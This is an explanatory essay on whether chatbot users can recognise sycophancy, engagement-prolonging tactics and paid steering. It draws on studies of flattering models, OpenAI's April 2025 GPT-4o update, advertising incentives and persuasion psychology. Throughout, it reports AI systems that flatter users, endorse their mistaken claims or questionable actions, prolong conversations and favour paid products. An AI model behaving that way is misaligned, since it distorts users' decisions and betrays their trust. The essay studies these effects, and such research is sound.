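# Whether users can recognise and resist flattery and engagement tactics in chatbots

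## What users would have to recognise, and where it comes from

Sycophancy in a chatbot is the tendency to agree with users, praise them or approve of what they have done more than the facts or the users' interests warrant. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, each week, according to its maker, OpenAI (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, 2026). Many people ask chatbots for advice about work, money and relationships, where a pleasing answer can do harm. Chatbot companies gain when users are satisfied and come back, and OpenAI has also sold advertising in ChatGPT since February 2026.

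People have long experience of flatterers and salesmen, and some skill at seeing through both. Whether that skill carries over to chatbots depends first on what users have to recognise. They may encounter sycophancy, tactics that prolong use, and paid recommendations. A person who is good at spotting one of these may well miss the others.

### Flattery, prolonged use and paid steering

Suppose a man shows a chatbot his plan to put his savings into a food truck. The chatbot praises him, saying he has a rare head for business. It agrees with his claim about the running costs, though his figure is half the real one. When he mentions that he has not told his wife, it validates his conduct, saying it takes courage to protect a dream from doubters. The validation is probably the hardest of the three to check, because he can't look up whether he ought to have told her.

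Early research dealt mostly with agreement. A popular definition of sycophancy is the tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. Rehani, de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, trace this definition to Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, give a simple example in which a model agrees that 18 minus 12 is 5 because the user said so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, widened the idea to what they call social sycophancy, where the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Such a reply can flatter users while contradicting them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did nothing wrong.

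Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame. Forum users had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every post. On average, the models' responses cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases, about the rate expected from random guessing. Reddit votes are not a moral authority, and the researchers acknowledge that their human comparisons probably reflect American norms.

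In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the chatbot responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. The table shows how many papers covered each kind of behaviour; a paper can be counted more than once.

| What the chatbot responds to | Open form | Subtle form |
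|---|---|---|
| A checkable claim | Contradicts a correct answer in favour of the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a flawed premise (11) |
| An opinion or value | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Picks evidence, or leaves out alternatives, to suit the user (16) |
| Ability or character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Defers to the user or lowers its standards (1) |
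| Feelings | Endorses the feelings, warranted or not (11) | Avoids comments that might cause discomfort (5) |

Ye and colleagues point to two tests of sycophancy, one of which ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model and the other as the least. The first measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the second measures validation and framing in personal advice. So a user who has seen a chatbot stand firm on facts still knows little about how it will respond to a question about a marital quarrel.

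The same researchers asked 106 specialists to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of these specialists, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single specialist's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any one specialist could stand in for the rest. Open flattery and other open responses to the person averaged 1.15, while subtle ones, such as deference or leaving out hurtful feedback, averaged 0.14, which is close to neutral. For responses to the user's position, the subtle and open forms scored about the same (1.20 and 1.13). The specialists had written descriptions and all the time they wanted, and they still did not reliably call softened criticism sycophantic, which is a reason to expect less of ordinary users.

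A chatbot's behaviour is engagement-driven if it makes conversations longer or more frequent for the provider's benefit, whether someone designed it or it emerged in training. For example, a woman tells a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend or partner, that she is going to bed, and it replies that it had been about to tell her a secret. Such behaviour is hard for users to recognise because innocent behaviour looks much the same. A chatbot that ends an answer about tax forms by offering to explain the deadlines may be padding the conversation or offering something the user needs.

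Paid steering is the easiest to define and possibly the hardest to see. Somebody asks for a quiet dishwasher at a certain price, and the chatbot puts one brand first because its manufacturer has paid, leaving out a cheaper machine that is just as quiet. A labelled advertisement underneath the answer would be a different thing, because the reader can see it and skip it. Steering inside the answer need leave no trace in the wording. To catch it, the user would have to know about either the payment or dishwashers. (Experimenters have built chatbots that do this, to find out whether people notice.)

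### How training on approval produces flattery

Sycophancy can arise from training without anyone arranging it, whereas a paid recommendation requires somebody to arrange the payment. After a language model has learned to continue text and practised on examples of good answers, developers usually put it through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the developers choose how much each one counts.

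In an invented example, a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If accuracy carries four fifths of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.64. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Developers could therefore reward flattery without intending to, since they may have raised the weight on approval for a good reason, such as catching useless answers.

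People tend to rate flattering responses more highly. Cheng and colleagues had 800 participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who used the sycophantic model rated the quality of its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale. Training a model on such ratings will teach it to flatter.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI, the new version not only complimented users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the 27th, the company had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

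The update combined several changes, including one to how ChatGPT used memory and an additional reward signal based on its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had already conceded in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback.

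Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, which called its findings an early assessment. The company made several changes at once and describes no experiment that added the thumbs signal alone, so the account supports only the claim that the signal probably contributed. The general mechanism has wider support. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 specialists, and 88.7% agreed that training on human preferences is the primary cause of sycophancy. This is opinion, though 47 of the specialists had written papers in the review.

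### How providers earn their money

A chatbot provider's incentives depend on how it makes money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four sources of income: consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage-based charges to developers, and advertising. A flat subscription gives the provider a reason to encourage renewal, but not to prolong conversations as such, because each extra message uses computing power and brings in no extra money. Advertising does reward longer conversations, or at least more frequent ones, because they make room for more advertisements. A provider that takes a share of purchases that begin in a chat benefits when users buy. Companion apps commonly sell subscriptions or paid extras to people who have grown fond of a character, so they are close to selling the attachment itself.

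OpenAI reported in August 2026 that ChatGPT's advertisements were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after launch. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, in 89 countries by OpenAI's count and 83 according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* (2026). The advertisements go to adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that cost $8 a month in the United States when it launched there. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans have no advertisements. When the test began, OpenAI said that free users could refuse advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages.

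OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics* explains to advertisers that the system matches advertisements to the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, to other signals from that person's use of ChatGPT. The system then holds an auction based on relevance as well as the bid. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, so a single click may be worth half the monthly price of ChatGPT Go. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user intends over several turns of the conversation in order to choose the advertisement.

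Before the first advertisement ran, OpenAI promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and would always be separate and clearly labelled. It also said that advertisers do not see conversations, that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it puts user trust ahead of revenue. If OpenAI keeps its word, the promise about answers rules out paid steering and the one about time removes one reason for prolonging conversations, though outsiders cannot easily check either. The advertising principles do not mention flattery, but OpenAI discourages it in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and already did so before April 2025.

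The formats have also changed since January, when OpenAI planned to put advertisements at the bottom of answers. In October it was testing some that appear while ChatGPT is still processing a request (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). In *Reimagining advertising with AI* (2026), the company announced another test, of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with a chatbot that a business sponsors. A promise about ChatGPT's own answers does little to help users in those conversations, since the sponsor presumably wants to sell something.

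Google has also tested advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and in December 2026 it was hiring an engineering director to build them for the Gemini app. *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google plans to use context from several messages, and that it has since made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) describes the aim as identifying commercial intent from conversations.

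Anthropic's published constitution for its chatbot, Claude, tells it to avoid both sycophancy and "trying to foster excessive engagement". Even a sincere policy against flattery evidently does not eliminate it. Ye and colleagues report that the company found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships.

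### When "the company wants my money" is the right explanation

A user who reads a gushing answer and thinks "the company wants my money" is making a claim about what caused that answer. Some users' theories about company motives are good, but a theory can be true of the industry without explaining a particular answer.

Chatbots sometimes flatter users because a company has told them to do so to sell something. For example, the owner of a writing app might instruct its chatbot to call every first chapter promising and then offer the paid editing plan. A user who suspected that the praise was a sales tactic would be right.

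The GPT-4o update only partly fits the claim. As far as OpenAI's account shows, nobody there set out to flatter people for profit. Yet a company that depends on satisfied users has reason to reward its model for satisfying them, and OpenAI decided to release the update because trial users liked it. Money helps explain why their approval counted for so much, but not why the model told a particular person that a bad idea was brilliant.

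The claim can also be false, because the chapter may really be promising or the user may have prompted the answer. Ye and colleagues cite research in which models adjusted their responses to leading questions, without any other pressure from the user. Anyone can download several of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested. A person who runs one on a home computer pays nobody for the conversation and no advertiser sees it, but the model still has the tendencies it acquired in training.

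Such mistakes can make users too trusting or too suspicious. A user who has read that advertisements do not influence the answers may conclude that the answers have no slant, though they could be slanted for other reasons. Another user, who attributes all praise to greed, will dismiss accurate praise too.

### From noticing to acting

For recognition to protect a user such as the man with the food truck, he must first notice that the chatbot has responded enthusiastically to every part of his plan. He may then infer a motive, for instance that its maker profits from happy customers. Next, he has to give the chatbot's praise and agreement less weight in his own estimate of the plan. Finally, he has to act differently, for example by asking for the three likeliest ways to lose the money, showing the figures to an accountant, or telling his wife.

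The process can stop at any step, and people can skip steps. The buyer might discount the praise because it sounds silly, without thinking about anyone's motives. He might also have a low opinion of the company and still buy the truck. A study in which people say they trust a chatbot less therefore does not show that it influences them less. To show that, a study must separately measure susceptibility, which is how far a message changes beliefs, intentions or choices.

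Experiments on these steps usually compare the averages of two groups. Cohen's d expresses the difference in standard deviations, the standard deviation being the usual measure of how widely individual scores are spread:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If trust ratings average 4.5 among people who have read a warning and 5.0 among people who haven't, with a standard deviation of 1.25, then d is 0.4 in size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that the average person in the higher group scores above about 66% of the lower group.

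A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a difference. In Cheng and colleagues' live-conversation experiment, which had 800 participants, people who had talked to the sycophantic model judged themselves more in the right by 1.03 points on the seven-point scale (raw points, not a d), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.26. If researchers repeated such a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. This interval is well above zero, so chance alone is a poor explanation. Bo and colleagues' experiment had 24 participants, and with so few people an interval is often wide enough to include both a large effect and almost none.

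## How people infer a motive behind praise

Most people have dealt with salespeople and seen thousands of advertisements, and they have probably noticed that people who want something from them often start by being nice. Consumer psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what a person knows about who tries to influence them, why, by what tactics, and how to respond. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) criticised theories of persuasion for ignoring this knowledge. Researchers had mostly asked which features of a message change people's opinion of a product, and had paid little attention to what people think when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them.

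### What people know about persuaders

In Friestad and Wright's model, a buyer draws on three kinds of knowledge. A woman shopping for a car knows something about cars, such as which ones break down (topic knowledge). She knows something about the dealer, for instance that he wants as much profit as he can get from each sale (agent knowledge). She also knows how selling works, so when he mentions another customer who is interested in the same car, she recognises an attempt to hurry her (persuasion knowledge).

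When people know little about a product, they rely more on what they know about persuasion, according to Xing's *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*, a summary of the paper. Many chatbot users are in this position. For example, someone who asks about the running costs of a food truck because they don't know them can't check the answer against their own knowledge, and can only judge whether it sounds like a sales pitch.

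People learn about persuasion tactics over a lifetime, and Friestad and Wright describe learning a new one as a change of meaning. Xing gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose followers at first read their posts as tips from a friend. Once followers learned that companies were paying for some of the posts, they read the same words as advertising and began to look for signs of sponsorship. A chatbot's "What a great question!" could change meaning in the same way. A user may take it for good manners until she reads that developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and after that she may find it hard to hear as a compliment. A user who has never had that thought has no reason to resist. Friestad and Wright's model does not establish how far lessons learned from car dealers will apply to a computer program.

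Persuasion knowledge can be wrong. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, describe it as including people's "assumptions" about what marketers hope to accomplish. For example, a shopper can be certain that a clerk works on commission when the shop pays a flat wage.

Persuasion knowledge can also increase trust, although most research has linked it to distrust. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Isaac and Grayson (2017) showed in four studies that people who draw on their persuasion knowledge sometimes find a seller more credible. For example, a shopper may see that a ten-year guarantee is there to sell washing machines, but also reason that a company making bad ones could not afford to offer it.

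### Why a busy shopper suspects less

People can know about a tactic and still fail to think of it when they meet it. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, examined when shoppers apply what they know about persuasion to a salesperson. They proposed that shoppers do so when they infer that the salesperson's behaviour may be motivated by a wish to persuade, and that this inference depends on how readily the motive comes to mind (its accessibility) and how much mental capacity the shopper has to spare.

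The idea about capacity draws on earlier work on how people judge one another. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) divided such judgements into three steps: seeing what someone is doing, deciding what trait it implies, and correcting for the situation. In one experiment, people watched somebody behave anxiously in a situation that would make most people anxious. In another, they listened to a man read out a political speech he had had no choice about writing. People with nothing else to do took the circumstances into account, but those performing a second task at the same time did not. For example, a shopper quickly judges a clerk to be friendly, but it takes effort to allow for the shop paying her to be friendly.

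Campbell and Kirmani compared targets, who had to keep up a conversation with the salesperson, to observers, who only watched. They also varied the timing of the flattery. The motive is obvious when a compliment comes before the purchase, because it could help close the sale, and less obvious when it comes afterwards. According to Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, targets and observers were equally sceptical when the motive was obvious, and both thought the salesperson less sincere. When it was less obvious, observers were still suspicious, but the busy targets were more inclined to take the compliment at face value. The differences in suspicion accounted for the differences in how sincere the salesperson seemed.

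The researchers could also change how suspicious people were without changing anything the salesperson did. Busy targets became more suspicious when the researchers first prompted them to think about persuasion motives, using material unrelated to the shop. When the prompts were about unrelated ideas instead, even observers with attention to spare could fail to use what they knew. General reminders about tactics did not have the same effect as thoughts about motives. Knowing that chatbots compliment users may therefore do a user little good unless she also thinks of a reason for the compliments.

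People's own aims also affect how readily they suspect an ulterior motive. Kirmani and Zhu (2007), in *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that people concerned with avoiding losses infer such motives more readily than people pursuing gains. Someone excited about opening a food truck is presumably thinking about gains, and so may be less likely to question praise for the idea.

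Attention affects how people respond to a motive even when someone states it outright. In an experiment in *Sales and sincerity* (2008), a study of people who recommend products to others, disclosing the recommender's financial motive improved opinions of that person, but only among people who could give the conversation their full attention. These listeners apparently gave the recommender some credit for candour.

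### The person flattered and the onlooker

Campbell and Kirmani's targets were busier than their observers, but they were also the ones receiving the compliment, and it is pleasant to be told that one has good taste. The Dutch psychologist Roos Vonk, who wrote the 2002 paper *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, puts more emphasis on this second difference. Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation* reports that onlookers tend to spot flattery quickly, while its target is less suspicious, likes the flatterer and is more inclined to do the flatterer favours. Vonk explains this by self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. A target who concludes that the flatterer is insincere has to give up the compliment as well.

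In flattery, the flatterer gets a favour, the target feels admired, and neither has much reason to question the exchange. Edward Jones, whose 1964 book began the modern study of ingratiation, called this the "autistic conspiracy", a term that is now dated. Vonk adds that many flatterers do not realise that they are flattering.

Flattered people may be less wary than onlookers because they are busy or because they want the compliment to be true. If they are only busy, they should become as wary as onlookers once they have time to think. If they want to believe the compliment, that time may only help them find reasons to. Campbell and Kirmani's priming result favours the first explanation, since a reminder made busy targets more suspicious. It doesn't rule out the second, because a reminder might also make it harder for people to fool themselves. Both are very likely at work, so having plenty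 of time to think may not be enough to protect chatbot users, who are still the ones being praised.

Onlookers can also infer a motive more easily when the flatterer visibly depends on the person being flattered. Vonk found in 1998 that likeable behaviour towards superiors arouses suspicion of ulterior motives. A chatbot is in some ways like an ideal subordinate, but it has no promotion to gain. The company behind it depends on its customers, but nothing in the conversation shows this.

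Still, onlookers have biases of their own. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta ran four experiments on people who watch someone else receive a compliment. When the flattery seemed sincere, onlookers could judge it favourably on reflection, but their spontaneous reaction was negative because they compared themselves with the person praised and felt envy. Some of the gap between targets and observers may therefore come from onlookers being too harsh. If so, a study that treats the onlooker's view as correct will exaggerate how gullible the target is.

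### Suspicion that the facts do not support

Shoppers can also suspect too much. Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke showed this at a sunglasses kiosk in *Deliberative and Automatic Bases of Suspicion* (2007). According to Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), 102 students bought sunglasses in the University of British Columbia's student union. The clerk complimented some students before they bought, gave others the same compliments afterwards ("They really suit you"), and only chatted with the rest. The students then answered questions about how trustworthy the clerk was.

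Flattery lowered shoppers' trust even when it came after the purchase. Main, Dahl and Darke call this a sinister attribution error. The term comes from Kramer's *Sinister Attribution Error* (1994), which describes exaggerated distrust that arises without any experience to justify it. Darke told Ray (2007), in *Suspicious minds*, that "we are programmed to assume the worst".

*Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, a doctoral thesis (Main, 2004), shows that people misjudge how much to allow for a salesperson's motive more in real shops than in written scenarios. People who read a scenario made a reasonable allowance for the motive when the flattery came before the purchase, but too large an allowance when it came after. Real shoppers hardly distinguished between the two and reacted to whether there had been any flattery at all. In another field experiment, the salesperson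 began with a negative comment, which should have made the later compliment more believable but helped only slightly.

Calling suspicion of praise after a sale an "error" assumes that payment ends the motive to flatter. That assumption is debatable, because a clerk who has just sold a pair of sunglasses may still want the customer to come back next summer, or at least not to return them. With a chatbot on a monthly subscription, payment doesn't end the motive, because the company always wants the next renewal.

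These results seem to conflict with Campbell and Kirmani's, in which busy targets became less suspicious when the motive was hard to see. Part of the conflict comes from the studies' different comparisons. Campbell and Kirmani compared targets with onlookers, while the kiosk study compared flattered buyers with buyers who heard no flattery. A flattered buyer can be warier than an unflattered one and still more trusting than an onlooker. This doesn't explain why timing affected one group of targets and hardly affected the other. Perhaps the students at the kiosk did not need to work out a motive because they already had a low opinion of salespeople. Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any degree of trust in sales agents, about the same as for national politicians. Applying such a stereotype takes little mental effort. If this explains the kiosk result, the result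 may not carry over to chatbots unless people have a similar stereotype of them.

Suspicion can also spread to sellers who did not cause it. Ray describes another study, by Darke and Robin Ritchie, in which people who had seen a deceptive advertisement responded worse to later ones, including those from other companies, even 24 hours later. Similarly, a user who catches one chatbot flattering them may start to doubt sound answers from another.

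Some people judge motives better than others, and having worked in sales seems to help. Main, Guo and White (2019), in *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings*, set up a table of free chocolates near the entrance of a business school. The man at the table told some passers-by that he worked for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. In a pretest, people had rated the company employee much more likely than the student to be trying to sell something (5.48 versus 3.41 on a seven-point scale). An observer timed how long each visitor stayed. Visitors who had worked in sales stayed 3.69 minutes with the student and 2.83 with the company employee, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. Visitors without sales experience stayed about equally long with the student (3.10 minutes) and the company employee (3.13).

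The study had only 84 visitors in four groups, and lingering over free chocolate is an indirect measure of trust. But the pattern fits Main and colleagues' preferred explanation that former salespeople can see the encounter from the seller's side and so notice when the seller has little to gain. Millions of people have worked in a shop, but hardly any chatbot users have the equivalent experience of training one.

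### How much weight to take away

A suspicious user still has to decide how much the praise is worth. She might ignore it entirely, but that would be a mistake if the chatbot praises good work more often than bad, because its praise then carries some information. The rule for extracting that information is Bayes' theorem, which is simplest to use with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Suppose a user wants to know whether her draft of a short story is good:

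posterior odds = prior odds × P(praise if good) / P(praise if bad)

The prior odds are what she believed before she read the reply, and the posterior odds are what she ought to believe afterwards. The fraction compares how often the chatbot praises good drafts with how often it praises bad ones.

Say she gives her draft a 40% chance of being good, and the chatbot praises 95% of good drafts. Out of 100 such drafts, 40 would be good, and the chatbot would praise 38 of them. If she thinks that it praises 30% of bad drafts, she would expect it to praise 18 of the 60 bad ones too, so praise raises her estimate to 38 out of 56, or about 68%. If she knows that it praises 80% of bad drafts, she would expect it to praise 48 of them, and her estimate rises only to 38 out of 86, or about 44%. Praise is about 3.2 times as likely for a good draft as for a bad one in the first case, and about 1.2 times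 as likely in the second.

| Share of bad drafts the chatbot praises | Chance her draft is good if it gets praise | Chance her draft is good if it gets none |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 68% | 5% |
| 80% | 44% | 14% |
| 95% | 40% | 40% |

In the bottom row, the chatbot praises good and bad drafts equally often, so its opinion is uninformative. In the middle row, praise from the flattering chatbot barely changes her estimate, but a reply without praise should lower it from 40% to 14%. A user who has learned to ignore this chatbot's compliments should therefore still listen to its criticism.

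The table also shows the size of both mistakes. If the true rate is 80% and she believes it is 30%, she ends up 24 percentage points too confident. If the true rate is 30% and she dismisses all praise as flattery, her confidence stays at 40% when it should be 68%, and she may throw away a good story. The more cynical view therefore produces a slightly larger error, of 28 points.

In a long conversation, ten compliments on the same draft may be worth little more than the first, even though each seems like new evidence. A chatbot that has praised a draft once will probably praise it again whatever its quality. With the 80% rate, each compliment multiplies the odds by about 1.2, so counting ten separately would take her from 40% to 79%. That calculation is valid only if each compliment is an independent verdict.

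Vanity can affect this calculation in two ways. It may lead the writer to underestimate how often bad drafts get praise, as Vonk's account would roughly predict, or it may inflate her prior. A writer who starts out 80% sure that her story is good will end up 83% sure even if she uses the correct rate of 80% for praise of bad drafts, so little of her confidence comes from the chatbot.

The formula is a standard for judging people's inferences, and nobody supposes that shoppers calculate it at the till. The shop experiments don't reveal how close people come to it, either. Campbell and Kirmani measured how sincere the salesperson seemed, and the kiosk questionnaire, as Chan describes it, asked about the clerk and the flattery. Neither measure shows whether the buyers came to think that the sunglasses suited them. (Flattery can also go on working after a person has seen through it.)

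Motive matters because it is a clue to the rate at which a source praises bad work, though it is not itself in the formula. A source that gains by pleasing people will probably do so more often. But a user who correctly identifies a profit motive can still badly misjudge the rate, since that motive is compatible with both 30% and 80%. She can also estimate the rate correctly without knowing the motive, if she has noticed that the chatbot praises everything.

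### What a chat window supplies

Inferring a motive should therefore protect a user when the motive comes to mind, she has enough free attention to correct her first impression, and she knows roughly how often the source praises work that doesn't deserve it. A chat window is good for giving her that attention, but poor for bringing the motive to mind or showing her how often the chatbot gives undeserved praise.

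In a shop, the price tags and the till constantly remind customers why the clerk is there. A user who asks a chatbot about a story she wrote has started the conversation herself and usually sees nothing for sale. A labelled advertisement under the answer may remind her of money, but it draws her attention to the advertiser rather than to the chatbot that called her story moving or the company that gains from her satisfaction.

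A chatbot user can more easily spare the attention to look for a motive behind praise than Campbell and Kirmani's shoppers could. The reply stays on the screen, no clerk is waiting, and she can reread it the next morning in a worse mood. But the problem she brought to the chatbot may take up much of her attention, and spoken conversation removes much of this advantage. Spare mental capacity also varies from person to person and with age.

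A chatbot user has almost no way to learn from ordinary use how often the chatbot praises bad drafts. A shopper who lingers at a kiosk can hear the clerk tell four people in a row that the glasses suit them, but a chatbot user sees only her own conversations and seldom finds out later which of her praised drafts were bad. Published tests help a little. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models told people they were not at fault when a forum had blamed them, but that figure concerns quarrels rather than short stories, and she would also need the rate for people who were in the right. Even if she worked out the rate for her own chatbot, she couldn't rely on it for long, because an update like OpenAI's of April 2025 can change it within days.

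## Whether users notice sycophancy during a conversation

A user has to notice that a chatbot is praising or agreeing with her too much before she can ask why it praises her or how often it praises everyone else. Few experiments directly test whether users notice. Most measure how much people like or trust a sycophantic chatbot, but people who rate it highly may have missed the flattery or may have noticed it and enjoyed it. Bo and colleagues came closer by letting people work with two chatbots and then asking what differences they had seen.

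### Two chatbots and a broken program

The participants were 24 undergraduates, aged 20 to 23, who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each had to fix two small programs, one that predicted whether a person has a high income and one that predicted the quality of a wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, with help from a highly sycophantic chatbot on one and a less sycophantic chatbot on the other.

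Both chatbots ran on the same model and received a list of the student's mistaken beliefs, which a hidden step inferred from the conversation. The sycophantic chatbot was told to go along with these mistakes. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the mistakes. For example, one program fitted its training data too closely to do well on new data. If a student wrongly thought it fitted the training data too loosely, the sycophantic chatbot would help to fix that nonexistent problem. The researchers wanted the chatbots to differ in how readily they agreed with students, not in how effusive they were.

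The researchers scored the repaired programs with F1, which combines the share of true cases a program finds with the share of its flagged cases that are true. They rescaled the scores so that 0% is the broken program and 100% is a program with every planted error fixed. Students gained 49% on average with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. If the chatbots were equally useful, chance would produce a difference this large about three times in a thousand.

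The students brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both to about the same degree. But they followed unhelpful advice in 47% of their work with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the other. One student received irrelevant code, spent several turns trying to make it run, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. They did notice some effects of sycophancy. They rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and thought that with it their program had improved more and they had been more engaged.

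In the interviews, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference. Another five mentioned differences that the researchers judged unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or the depth of explanations. Together, these two groups make up the 71% who, according to the paper, did not notice. The other seven described something like sycophancy, for instance that one chatbot simply confirmed their ideas. The sample is small, so the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 49% for the share who would notice.

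The figure may also be too pessimistic, because students may have noticed sycophancy without mentioning it. The interviewers asked an open question about differences, and a student may have thought constant agreement too ordinary to report. Many first said they had noticed nothing but, when pressed, listed discrepancies they had not felt sure about. One student said that the less sycophantic chatbot "focuses more on the truth and reality", but the researchers counted this student among the five because the student had named a difference in tone.

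Many students who noticed a difference blamed themselves for it. One who had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions had not been open enough. These explanations are partly right, since the chatbot was following the students' lead, but they gave the students no reason to distrust it.

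General knowledge of the problem did not help much either. Twelve students told the interviewers about real chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Going by the participant numbers in the paper, four of these twelve identified sycophancy in the experiment, compared with three of the other twelve. One of those who missed it, the same student who blamed uninformed questions for the poor result, said that agreement made them "take things with a grain of salt" and that they would rather have a rude chatbot.

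Students who used chatbots often were no more likely than other students to notice the sycophancy, but it did less harm to the accuracy of their beliefs. In a sample of 24, this may be a fluke, or frequent users may have habits, such as asking for other options, that protect them whether or not they notice the sycophancy.

The contrast between the two chatbots was easier to notice because it was probably stronger than in real life, since the hidden step made the less sycophantic chatbot more corrective than an ordinary one. But the students used the chatbots on different problems and never saw two answers to the same question, which made noticing harder.

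### When agreement looks like objectivity

A person who asks for advice about a quarrel cannot test the answer the way a student can run a program to see whether it works. The final version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, reports three experiments on such advice with 2,405 participants in total, and compares the advice of eleven models with that of people. On general questions about personal problems, human advisers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, and the models did so in about 87%. Most replies took no clear position and are excluded from this comparison. The paper describes the models' rate as 48% higher, but the gap is 48 percentage points, so the models' rate was more than double. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of questionable actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's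 signature onto a document. Someone used to chatbots like these has little reason to find another approving answer unusual.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves as the person at fault in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that took their side or went against them. In the second, 801 people did the same, but the researchers told some of them that a human had written the reply. The third was the eight-turn live-chat experiment about people's own conflicts.

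| Experiment | Participants | How far in the right they felt | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying supposed author | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received critical ones. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one.

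People who chatted with the sycophantic model trusted its ability and its integrity more, by a little under half a point on a scale from 0 to 7, and were more willing to use it again. In the second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the researchers found no sign that this belief made sycophancy influence them less.

None of these measures shows whether people noticed the sycophancy. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 preprint, in which Cheng and colleagues examined participants' written impressions of the AI. About 7% of those who encountered the sycophantic model described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical model, a difference well within chance. The *Science* paper says that participants "frequently" described sycophantic models this way, which is a strong word for 7%, but more people may have had the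 thought without writing it down. More importantly, siding with the user did not make people less likely to call the model objective.

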